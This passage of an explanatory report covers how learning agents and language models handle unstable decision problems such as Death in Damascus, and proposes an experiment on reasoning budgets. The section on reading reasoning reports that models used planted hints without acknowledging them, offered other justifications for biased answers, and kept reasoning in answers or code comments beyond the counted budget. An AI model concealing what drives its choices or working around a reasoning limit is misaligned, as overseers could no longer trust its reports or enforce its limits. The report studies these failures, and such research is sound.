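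Suppose ε stays at 0.1 and the step size is small. While the agent favors Aleppo, going there gives an average reward of 1 and staying in Damascus gives 9. Aleppo's learned value falls and Damascus's rises, and soon the agent favors Damascus. Both values end up near 1.8, with the agent switching back and forth between the cities. The values are nearly tied, much as they are for the man at equilibrium, but the agent always breaks the tie in a way that Death can read from its policy. It survives only 18% of the time, and less if it explores less.

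A softmax agent can do better because it doesn't have to favor one city by a wide margin. When its values are equal, it mixes evenly at any temperature. But Bell and colleagues construct a three-act problem, the Repellor Problem, in which a softmax agent with a falling temperature also fails. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities of the acts, the expected rewards are

U(1) = p₂ + B · p₁, U(2) = p₃ + B · p₂, U(3) = p₁ + B · p₃,
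where B = 8,788 · (p₁ − 1/4)(p₂ − 1/4)(p₃ − 1/4) if every act has a probability of at least 1/4, and B = 0 otherwise.

Without B, this is the three-act problem in which Joyce's illustrative rule returned to its starting point every six rounds. The extra term rewards the agent for taking the act it is already most likely to take, but only while its policy is close to even. For example, at probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, B is about 4.9 and the rewards for the three acts are 2.05, 1.94 and 1.92. The most likely act has the highest reward, so the agent becomes even more likely to take it.

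Even mixing is the only ratifiable policy, and the proof shows that the agent can't converge to it. Let g be the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities. Close to even mixing, B is at least 4, so the reward for the most likely act is at least 3g higher than for the least likely one. The other two comparisons between acts can each pull the learned values together by at most g, which leaves a net push apart of at least g. The existing differences between the learned values slightly counteract this push, but they become tiny compared with g as the temperature falls. The last part of the proof shows that the probability of random rewards holding the agent near even mixing is zero.

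The same difficulty arises in deliberation without learning. Someone deliberating by Joyce's rule about a predictor with these payoffs would also move away from equal credences, unless she started exactly there. In the twin problem, an agent who moved away from the unstable tie could reach another equilibrium, but here there is no other. Missing the equilibrium also lowers the payoff. Mixing the acts equally earns about 2.03 per trial, while a policy that gives any act a probability below 1/4 earns at most 1/3.

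### Simulations and long-run shares

Softmax agents reach equilibrium in many problems if their temperature falls slowly. Bell and colleagues tested this on an asymmetric Death in Damascus, in which the agent gets 5 instead of 0 if Death finds it in Aleppo. Going to Aleppo two-thirds of the time is both the ratifiable policy and the best one, and it earns 6.67 on average. They set the temperature on trial n to 1/nᵏ and counted a run as converged if the learned value of Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 trials. An agent stuck in Aleppo would learn a value of about 5. They ran 20,000 simulations for each value of k at intervals of 0.025, and 510,000 for each of the more closely spaced values between 0.5 and 0.55.

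Agents whose temperature fell slowly enough converged reliably, and the curve of success rates repeatedly had a kink at k = 0.5. Bell and colleagues don't explain the kink. One plausible reason is that the error in an average of n rewards shrinks like 1/√n. If the temperature falls faster than that, small errors in the learned values can push the policy to one extreme, and the agent may stop choosing Damascus after a few unlucky visits.

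Bell and colleagues also tried a loss-averse version of rock-paper-scissors. The opponent plays each move with the same probability as the agent, and the agent gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. Five softmax runs with temperature 1/log t on trial t failed to settle. Five epsilon-greedy runs with ε = 0.01 switched between moves in longer and longer phases. Bell and colleagues conjecture that slowly cooling softmax agents never converge in this game, but they couldn't prove it.

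The epsilon-greedy agent never reaches equilibrium, but it loses less than it would there. The game's only ratifiable policy is to mix evenly, which loses 3 per round on average, more than any other policy. An agent that always played rock would draw every time. The epsilon-greedy agent nearly always plays one move or another with 99% probability, so it loses only about 0.09 per round.

Even if an agent's policy never settles, the share of trials on which it takes each act may converge. Bell and colleagues examine this possibility for agents that are almost always nearly certain to take one act, such as epsilon-greedy agents with a shrinking ε. If the shares converge, an act with a positive share yields nearly all its rewards while the agent is nearly certain to take it, so its learned value approaches its expected reward under a policy of always taking it. This expected reward must be the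 same for all acts with positive shares, or the agent would drop the worse ones. If there are several such acts, then for each of them, some other act must look at least as good while the agent favors the first. Otherwise, the agent could keep taking the first act forever.

In the asymmetric problem, always going to Aleppo yields 5 and always staying in Damascus yields 0. These results therefore imply that the agent can't divide its time between the cities in any stable proportion. A further theorem rules out spending nearly all of it in Damascus, provided that exploration is spread out normally. If the shares converge at all, the agent is in Aleppo on practically every trial and gets a reward of about 5. Its long-run behavior is then no closer to the two-thirds equilibrium than its policy is.

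### Stopping at a checkpoint

A learner goes through trials instead of rounds of deliberation. Trials demand more of the agent, because it has to meet Death on each one. Bell and colleagues remark that convergence was often slow given how simple their problems were, and a man who will meet Death only once can't run 5,000 trials first. He could train in a simulation, but the simulated Death would have to respond to his policy as the real one does. The developer of the careful car ran into trouble because the drivers in the experiment did not respond to the car's policy.

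The learner's policy corresponds to act credences, and its learned values correspond to expected utilities. The learner has no counterpart to a credence about what is in Death's book. Its policy also can't be mistaken about what the agent will do, as Mary's credence was when she was interrupted. A softmax agent whose policy gives an act a probability of 25% takes it a quarter of the time. A deliberator recalculates the utility of every option from its latest credences, while a learner's values still reflect rewards it earned under earlier policies. That delay helps explain why the phases lengthened in rock-paper-scissors, where the values were averages over the agent's whole history and each reversal had more history to outweigh.

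Training ends at some checkpoint, a saved copy of the agent, whether or not the policy has settled. How much the agent loses from stopping training early depends on how it chooses afterwards. One example is a softmax agent that has learned accurate values at a fixed temperature in the asymmetric problem.

| Temperature when training stops | Probability of going to Aleppo | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
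| 10 | 0.545 | 6.45 |
| 1 | 0.631 | 6.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.662 | 6.67 |
| Limit | 0.667 | 6.67 |

Stopping at a temperature of 1 lowers the agent's payoff by about 0.02 per trial if it keeps randomizing. But if the developer switches off exploration and has it take the act with the higher value, it always goes to Aleppo and earns 5. The absent-minded driver lost his payoff in the same way when he acted on a tiny difference left by rounding.

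The resting points in the table are *quantal response equilibria*, at which better acts are more likely but every act has some chance of being chosen. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) surveys correspondences between game theory and reinforcement learning. It explains that exploration at a fixed temperature leads to equilibria of this kind, which approach Nash equilibria as the temperature falls to zero.

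The survey also warns against trusting the last checkpoint. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Garrido-Merchán simulates two players who each respond to the other's average past play. After 20,000 steps, each has played heads 50.25% of the time. This average is a good policy because it is close to the equilibrium of one half. But at every step, each player's current policy is to play one side for certain, which is as bad as a policy can be because an opponent who knew it could win every time.

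Deploying the average policy is therefore sensible in matching pennies, but not in general. It works there because each player responds to the other's whole history. Bell and colleagues' Death instead responds to the agent's current policy, and in the asymmetric problem an epsilon-greedy agent's average policy may be to go to Aleppo nearly always.

A developer can't detect the problem from a steady reward either. The epsilon-greedy agent that survived 18% of the time would have a fairly flat learning curve, with an average reward of 1.8 per trial. Garrido-Merchán recommends measuring how much an agent could gain by switching to its best response. For this agent, the gain is 7.2, because the city it currently avoids yields 9. To measure this, the developer would have to hold the policy fixed and try both cities, which takes more trials.

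### Mixtures of policies

Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, weakens the requirement that a single policy be in equilibrium. In this literature, a policy is "performatively stable" if it is optimal in the environment it brings about, which amounts to ratifiability. Mandal instead considers mixtures of policies, such as all the policies a learner has used during training. Each episode uses one policy drawn at random from the mixture, and the environment responds to that policy. The mixture is stable if no single alternative policy would have earned more, on average, in the environments that the drawn policies produced.

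Randomizing over policies helps against the Death who goes to whichever city the agent is more likely to choose. No single policy is ratifiable against him. But suppose the agent is equally likely to adopt a policy of going to Aleppo 51% of the time or a policy of going there 49% of the time. Death waits in Aleppo if the agent adopts the first policy and in Damascus if it adopts the second, so the agent survives 49% of the time either way. With Death's locations held fixed, always going to the same city would have saved the agent 50% of the time, so the mixture is within one percentage point of stability.

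For problems with only one situation, Mandal's results imply that a simple learning rule, which favors acts according to their accumulated rewards, reaches stability in this sense in any environment. The shortfall shrinks like 1/√T over T trials. With several situations, the guarantee covers only a *local* kind of stability, which weights each situation by how often the learner's own policies reach it. An alternative policy might still do better by reaching situations the learner rarely sees. Mandal gives an example in which local stability is exactly achievable, but every mixture falls short of full stability by at least a fixed amount.

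The 1/√T guarantee is useful to a developer who has to stop training at some point, but less useful to an agent that has to make one choice. Once chance has selected the 51% policy, the agent can work out that Death is in Aleppo, and under causal decision theory it should then stay in Damascus, so the mixture is stable only for an agent that doesn't reconsider after the draw.

Garrido-Merchán goes further, arguing that Nash equilibrium is a good consistency condition but a poor target for learning, partly because a game can have several equilibria with different payoffs, as the twin problem does. Garrido-Merchán prefers weaker targets such as *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed act. Defenders of the equilibrium-then-pick view could accept this argument, since they don't claim that every agent can reach equilibrium.

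### Agents that evaluate whole policies

Some recent agents seek the policy that earns the most reward in the environment it brings about, whether or not that policy is ratifiable. Chen and Huang (2025) give an algorithm for this in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*. The algorithm tries slightly different policies, lets the environment respond to each, and moves in the direction that raises the total reward. They prove that it finds a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time if the environment responds smoothly and not too strongly compared with a term that rewards the agent for randomizing.

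The two aims can conflict. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the average reward is 5 + 5q, where q is the probability of taking one box, so a learner that compares policies favors a higher q. But a learner that compares acts under its current policy lowers q, because taking both boxes yields 5 more than taking one.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built another agent that compares whole policies. It uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents that can't assign sensible probabilities to some possibilities. Such an agent assumes the worst about those possibilities and chooses the policy with the best expected reward on that assumption.

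In their Newcomb experiment, the transparent box holds 1 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. The predictor reads the agent's probability q of taking one box, and with accuracy a predicts one box with probability q(2a − 1) + 1 − a. The agent's average reward is therefore

10 · (q(2a − 1) + 1 − a) + (1 − q).

This rises with q if the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55 and falls if it is below. With a 90% accurate predictor, for example, taking one box earns 9 and taking both earns 2. Over 1,000 episodes, the agent took one box above that threshold and both boxes below it, consistent with the formula. Aryal and colleagues report that the agent also found the best policies in both versions of Death in Damascus and in the twin coordination game.

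The agent in Aryal and colleagues' Newcomb experiment was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so, as they write, "there is nothing to be learned". It also had no worst case to guard against, and any program that calculated each policy's average payoff would have done as well. In the experiment where the agent did learn, one of two options might carry a hidden risk of losing 1,000, and that risk didn't depend on the agent's policy. The agent suffered catastrophes in 4% of runs, against 65% for an ordinary Bayesian agent that wrongly started out nearly certain that its world was safe. This result shows the benefit of caution, but it isn't evidence that the agent could learn to solve Newcomb's problem. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* develops a theory of agents that face Newcomb-like problems repeatedly.

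The infra-Bayesian agent searches for the best policy instead of an equilibrium. In Death in Damascus the best policy is the equilibrium, so the agent reaches it anyway, but in Newcomb's problem the agent departs from causal decision theory. The search can be long because the agent compares policies on a grid. With ten acts and steps of one percentage point, a full grid would contain more than four trillion policies. Interruption would still harm the agent less than it harms a deliberator whose utilities shift in every round. Each policy's value stays the same throughout the search, so the best policy found so far never gets worse as the search continues.

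## Language models that predict their own choices under a reasoning budget

A reinforcement learner adjusts its policy over thousands of trials, but a language model can reason in writing about a single decision before it acts. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each at random according to probabilities it has just computed. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can limit that reasoning to a fixed number of tokens. A model can therefore run out of time before it finishes deliberating, as Mary did.

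To follow Skyrms's loop in Death in Damascus, a model would have to forecast which city it will choose, revalue both cities given that forecast, and recognize when the values have stopped changing. It would then have to break the tie in a way Death can't predict. Researchers have tested all of these abilities, but separately and mostly for other purposes.

### Forecasting its own choice

In 2024, Binder and colleagues trained language models to predict their own answers to hypothetical questions. For each comparison, they trained a second model to predict the first model's answers from the same records of its behavior. If the first model still predicts itself better, it may be using information that an outsider lacks, which researchers call *privileged access*. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), the trained models had this advantage.

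Others doubt that the advantage comes from introspection. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models with different training data may differ in how well they predict anything. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the further objection that models are good at predicting whatever resembles them, and a model resembles itself most.

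Newer results conflict. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models explained their answers, and other models used the explanations to predict what the first ones would do. A model's own explanations improved these predictions more than explanations by outside models did, even when the outside models were stronger. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeats the two-model comparison with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Training made both much better at judging claims about their own behavior, but each did no better than the other model did after training on the same claims. In the tests that *Can LLMs Introspect?* examines, a simple linear classifier given only the question matches the model's performance.

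A deliberator can use any accurate forecast of its own choice, including one made without privileged access to its own workings. But if outsiders can forecast the model's choice equally well, so can Death, the predictor in the Death in Damascus problem.

A bigger gap in this evidence is that the forecast never affects the behavior it predicts, so none of these experiments measures whether a forecast stays accurate after the model has read it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to choose between options by giving each feature a randomly chosen weight, then asked for the weights in a separate conversation. The models reported them accurately, but they may have been retrieving a stored fact about themselves. A stored fact wouldn't be enough to predict the model's choice in Death in Damascus, where its leaning keeps changing.

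### Revaluing the options

The best-known test of how models reason about problems like Newcomb's is a question set, now called DTBench, that Oesterheld and others published in 2024. Epoch AI counts 407 questions with objectively correct answers and 130 about attitudes, such as whether to take one box. In one question, which *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reproduces, Alice is about to face Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and must decide whether to buy and wear a sleep mask. Random guessing scores 40% on the questions with correct answers. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 was getting 98% of them right by August 2026.

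So the best models know the theory, but Skyrms's loop also requires mutually consistent credences about the act, the book, and the book given the act. Cooper and colleagues test consistency separately, checking, for example, that a model doesn't give "A and B" a higher probability than another instance of the same model gives A. Even the best models on this test are well below the maximum score.

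Models also tend to favor evidential decision theory over causal decision theory. In *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal blog post from early 2026, all seven chat models took one box. When the author cut the million dollars to $1,001, DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes. DeepSeek and Grok both calculated that one box was worth about $990 and two boxes about $1,010, but Grok still took one box. Those are evidential values, so even DeepSeek's switch wasn't causal reasoning. A University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, collected 5,760 answers to varied Newcomb-like problems and found about 84% support for evidential decision theory. The models also answered 93.8% of the questions about evidential theory correctly, compared with 48.7% for causal theory.

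*Opus 4.7 Part 1* quotes a question about whether an AI assistant must warn its user that a program will learn to behave as causal decision theory prescribes. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "No" all four times. The attitude score counts this as the causal answer, though a model could give it without accepting causal decision theory. A model's general leaning still matters here, because an evidential decision theorist has nothing to deliberate about in Death in Damascus. A test of causal deliberation would therefore have to tell the model which theory to apply.

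A model can go back and forth in its reasoning without being in Skyrms's loop. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, a research note from August 2026, includes Kimi K2.6's reasoning in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. Kimi argues for defecting, then for cooperating, and keeps raising doubts before it settles on cooperating. But if q is its credence that the copy cooperates, the expected causal payoff is 2q − 1 for cooperating and 2q for defecting, so defecting is better by 1 whatever Kimi expects to do. Changes in that expectation therefore can't explain the wavering on causal grounds, and Kimi is instead wavering between decision theories.

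*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly whether models revise a calculation when a math or programming problem changes while they are working on it. Late changes lowered accuracy by up to 60%, often because a model doubted the update and kept using the old figures. Adding a sentence in the model's own voice saying that it had verified the update fixed this on the two easier sets of math problems but not on the harder tasks. A model deliberating about its own choice would have to accept repeated updates about itself.

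### Cut off in the middle

To find out what a model would answer if time ran out, researchers cut its reasoning short and make it answer immediately. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this after every sentence of the model's reasoning. The table gives the range across six configurations of small and medium-sized open models.

| Task | Problems where the forced answer never changes | Average number of changes per problem |
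|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 50–68% | 2.2–4.3 |
| Math with a numerical answer | 8–31% | 6.8–13.8 |
| Writing a search query | 54–88% | 0.2–0.9 |
| Choosing a software tool | 87–99% | 0.0–0.8 |

Many of the changes are brief. Datta and colleagues treat an answer that changes and returns within a few sentences as noise, and after they smooth out these reversals, the average number of changes on multiple-choice questions falls below one. Smoothing is reasonable for exam questions. In an unstable problem, though, we would expect reversals from a deliberator whose rule overshoots, so smoothing might remove the effect under study.

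Models are usually more accurate when they can reason for longer. Wu and colleagues cut models off at points between 10% and 90% of their full reasoning and found that later cuts mostly gave better answers. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), nearly half of the originally correct answers stayed correct when models kept only the first quarter of their reasoning, and some wrong answers became correct.

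Some models perform badly when their reasoning is cut off. In *Broken Chains* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 53% of the time when it answered without written reasoning, but only 17% of the time when its reasoning was truncated at half its usual token budget. Grok kept an accuracy of 80–90% on less than a third of its budget. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports that with a limit of 512 tokens on grade-school math problems, 99.0% of finished runs were correct, compared with 31.8% of truncated runs. Part of that difference must arise because harder problems need more tokens. With a limit of 128 tokens, nearly all the truncated runs contained no answer, whereas Mary always had one act ahead of the other.

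A model forced to answer early doesn't always make the best use of its unfinished reasoning. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave partial reasoning from seven models to Jev, a system that chooses among options without writing reasoning of its own. At a budget of 1,500 tokens, Jev's choices were 4.1 percentage points more accurate than the models' own forced answers.

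Nearly all of these tasks have a fixed right answer. The solution to a math problem is the same whatever the model expects to write, so more reasoning can bring the model closer to it. Neither of the cities in Death in Damascus is the right answer, so accuracy can't measure the model's performance there. The closest study of budgets and *choices* is *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), which uses 285 dilemmas to test whether models at different levels of thinking effort put protecting a particular subject ahead of comparing the consequences. More effort made several models less likely to do so, but there was no uniform trend. However, these dilemmas aren't unstable, because nothing in them depends on a prediction of the model's choice.

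*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) defines quantities that could be adapted to unstable problems. At any point in the reasoning, the *commitment* is the probability that the answer would be correct if the model stopped now, and the *verdict* is the probability that its final answer will be correct. The *drift* is the expected change in the commitment at the next step. The verdict's expected change is zero, because it averages over every way the reasoning might continue. (Skyrms's condition M requires the same of a deliberator's credences.) For Death in Damascus, an experimenter could replace "correct" with "Aleppo", then measure which city the model would name if interrupted and whether further reasoning would predictably change its answer.

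### Knowing when it has settled

One way to judge whether a model has finished reasoning is to ask for its answer repeatedly and stop when the replies agree. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) tested 3,520 versions of this rule on recorded reasoning, and none both saved tokens and kept accuracy within preset limits. On one math problem, a model gave the answer 37 ten times in a row before reaching the correct answer, 46.

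When reasoning was stopped once twelve replies agreed, about one stop in nine locked in an answer that the model would later have abandoned. Of those 216 stops, 155 prevented the model from correcting a mistake, and only 16 saved a correct answer that it would have lost. Asking the model for its answer also seems to create some of the answers. In the first tenth of the reasoning, rewording the request changed the reply 54% of the time, compared with 16% towards the end.

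This is compatible with the finding that answers often stop changing early. Datta and colleagues located the last change by looking back over the finished reasoning, which a model can't do while it is still deciding when to stop. They also trained a classifier on the model's internal activity to predict whether the current answer would be the final one. It saved 500 tokens per problem and lowered accuracy by less than two points. Mo and colleagues' method, which uses the model's confidence in a trial answer at natural breaks in the reasoning, saved 28% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by half a point.

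In an unstable problem, even a perfect measure of agreement between a model's answers would not show whether its deliberation had settled. On her gentle path, Mary would give the same answer after every round without ever reaching equilibrium. At equilibrium, she could answer differently from one request to the next even though her credences had settled. A model would instead have to check that its forecast of its own choice had stopped changing and that its options had equal expected utility.

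A model with a deadline must also notice when no time is left. *Late but Valuable* (2026) tests whether a model accepts its current result when no further work can fit before the cutoff. The model took the best final action in 668 of 1,200 cases when it could think first, and in 74 when it couldn't. But thinking takes time, and as thinking effort went from low to high, the share of answers that arrived within ten seconds fell from 99.8% to 91.1%.

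### Breaking the tie

Some models calculate an equilibrium and then pick a single act. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six models play versions of matching pennies with different prizes, in which the only equilibrium is mixed. In a random sample of replies that Foster read, all 16 from Gemma 4 and all 12 from Qwen3.8 worked out the equilibrium probabilities and then chose one act, as did all 20 from Claude Haiku 5.5 in the mismatching role. In one reply, Gemma wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one".

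On the equilibrium-then-pick view, there is nothing wrong with this reply so long as the model can't foresee its pick. Yet the picks followed a pattern. When the payoffs were symmetrical, Gemma 4 in the matching role chose the option listed first in all 1,440 replies, and the other five models did so at least 96% of the time. When the matching player's prize for one act was eight times the basic prize, all six chose that act in at least 95% of replies, although the equilibrium probability was still one half. (People do the same; in the original experiment with human players, 96% chose it.)

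A model with such habits is in equilibrium only as long as it doesn't know about them. Asking it to choose at random doesn't solve the problem. *Failure to Mix* (2025) found that then-current models couldn't match a requested distribution, and Foster confirms this on newer ones. When told to choose one of two letters with probability one half, Haiku chose it 63% of the time and GPT-6 Luna 84%. When the requested probabilities were unequal, Haiku and Gemini 3.8 Flash always chose the likelier letter. Written reasoning made the errors worse, doubling Qwen3.8's average from 9 to 18 percentage points. The reasoning varied from run to run but kept leading to the same choice.

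When Foster showed the models their earlier choices, most came close to choosing each letter equally often, but they did so by alternating. They switched letters 80–99% of the time, so anyone who had seen the last choice could usually have guessed the next.

How much predictability lowers the model's chance of survival depends on what Death knows. Computers usually draw tokens with a pseudo-random generator, whose output is fully determined by a starting number called the *seed*. If Death has the model, the prompt and the seed, he can reproduce the reply exactly, as long as his hardware does the arithmetic the same way. Without the seed, he can only estimate the probability of each choice by running the model many times. Suppose he writes down the city the model is more likely to choose, and one entry in ten goes wrong as before. If the model chooses that city with probability m, it survives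 with probability 0.9 − 0.8m. The table, calculated for this report, treats the figures for Haiku and Luna as their probabilities of choosing a city.

| Probability of the likelier city | Survival if Death knows the probabilities | Survival if Death also knows the seed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.63 (Haiku) | 40% | 10% |
| 0.84 (Luna) | 23% | 10% |
| 1.00 | 10% | 10% |

Even the middle column overstates how well the models do, because the shares for Haiku and Luna are averages over differently worded prompts. Gemini chose the named letter 51% of the time overall, close to the ideal 50%, but 35% of the time when that letter came first in the list and 67% when it came second. Against a Death who saw the prompt, it would survive about 37% of the time.

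An outside source of random numbers works much better. With a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1, all six of Foster's models came about as close to the requested probabilities as exact compliance would have. In the game, however, using the tool was optional, and Gemma 4 used it in 98% of decisions with symmetrical payoffs but in only 7% of the others. An opponent who had studied the models' choices could still earn 4–14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the six. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) separates deciding to randomize from generating random numbers, and finds that stronger models can be prompted to randomize more, especially when told that randomizing is the equilibrium.

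### Reading the reasoning as deliberation

A model's written reasoning can leave out what drives its choice, so reading it may not show whether the model is deliberating in Skyrms's sense. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models used hints that researchers had planted in the question but acknowledged them in only a minority of their written reasoning. When asked to explain biased answers, the models usually offered other justifications. The survey compares this to classic experiments in which people confidently gave reasons that demonstrably hadn't caused their choices.

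A model can also keep writing after its choice is fixed. Qwen3-4B wrote an average of 760 more tokens after its forced answer last changed. Datta and colleagues suggest that much of this text is explanation after the fact. Some of it may be checking, which can be worthwhile even when it doesn't change the answer.

Models can also reason outside the tokens that a budget counts. Wu and colleagues found that models interrupted early on hard problems sometimes wrote answers up to ten times the normal length, because they kept reasoning inside the answer. In programming tasks, they did so in code comments. Someone who capped the reasoning and counted only those tokens would think the model had deliberated for one round when it had taken several. When only told to hurry, some models instead abandoned their reasoning almost at once and gave wrong answers.

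The written reasoning does affect the choice, though. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, inserting a passage that gave priority to protection made the model more likely to choose accordingly. This kind of intervention is better evidence of an effect than the transcript alone. A model may well have read about Death in Damascus, and it could write "now that I expect to go to Aleppo, Damascus looks better" without any change in its leanings. To find out whether the forecast affects the choice, an experimenter would have to change the forecast and see whether the choice changes.

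### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested a language model on Death in Damascus under different reasoning budgets. The methods exist, and the experiment could be fairly simple.

The experimenter would tell the model to apply causal decision theory and give it the problem under new names, so that it couldn't just recall the standard discussion. A program would serve as an actual predictor. Before each trial, it would run copies of the model on the same prompt and budget and record the city they chose most often, but one time in ten it would record the wrong city. The experimenter would vary the budget from no reasoning to several thousand tokens, count any reasoning in the answer toward the budget, and swap the names and order of the cities.

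At several points in each run, the experimenter would copy the unfinished reasoning and continue it in separate branches, leaving the original run undisturbed. In one branch, the experimenter would ask the model to forecast its final choice, and in another, force it to choose immediately. The remaining branches would continue to the end to measure how accurate the forecast was. In further copies, the experimenter would insert a forecast of 20%, 50% or 80% for Aleppo. A model that revalues its options should favor Aleppo after the 20% forecast and Damascus after the 80% forecast. If it chooses the same city each time, its reasoning isn't carrying out Skyrms's loop, even if the text appears to describe it.

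The costly ride to Aleppo would make a better test than the original story. In the symmetrical case, a forecast of 50% may only be the model's usual answer for two options, but with the costly ride the equilibrium is 7/16, or about 44%. The model's forecast should hold steady at that value, and if it is accurate, the model should go to Aleppo on about 44% of runs. Telling 44% from 50% reliably takes around 500 runs for each budget, both with and without a random-number tool.
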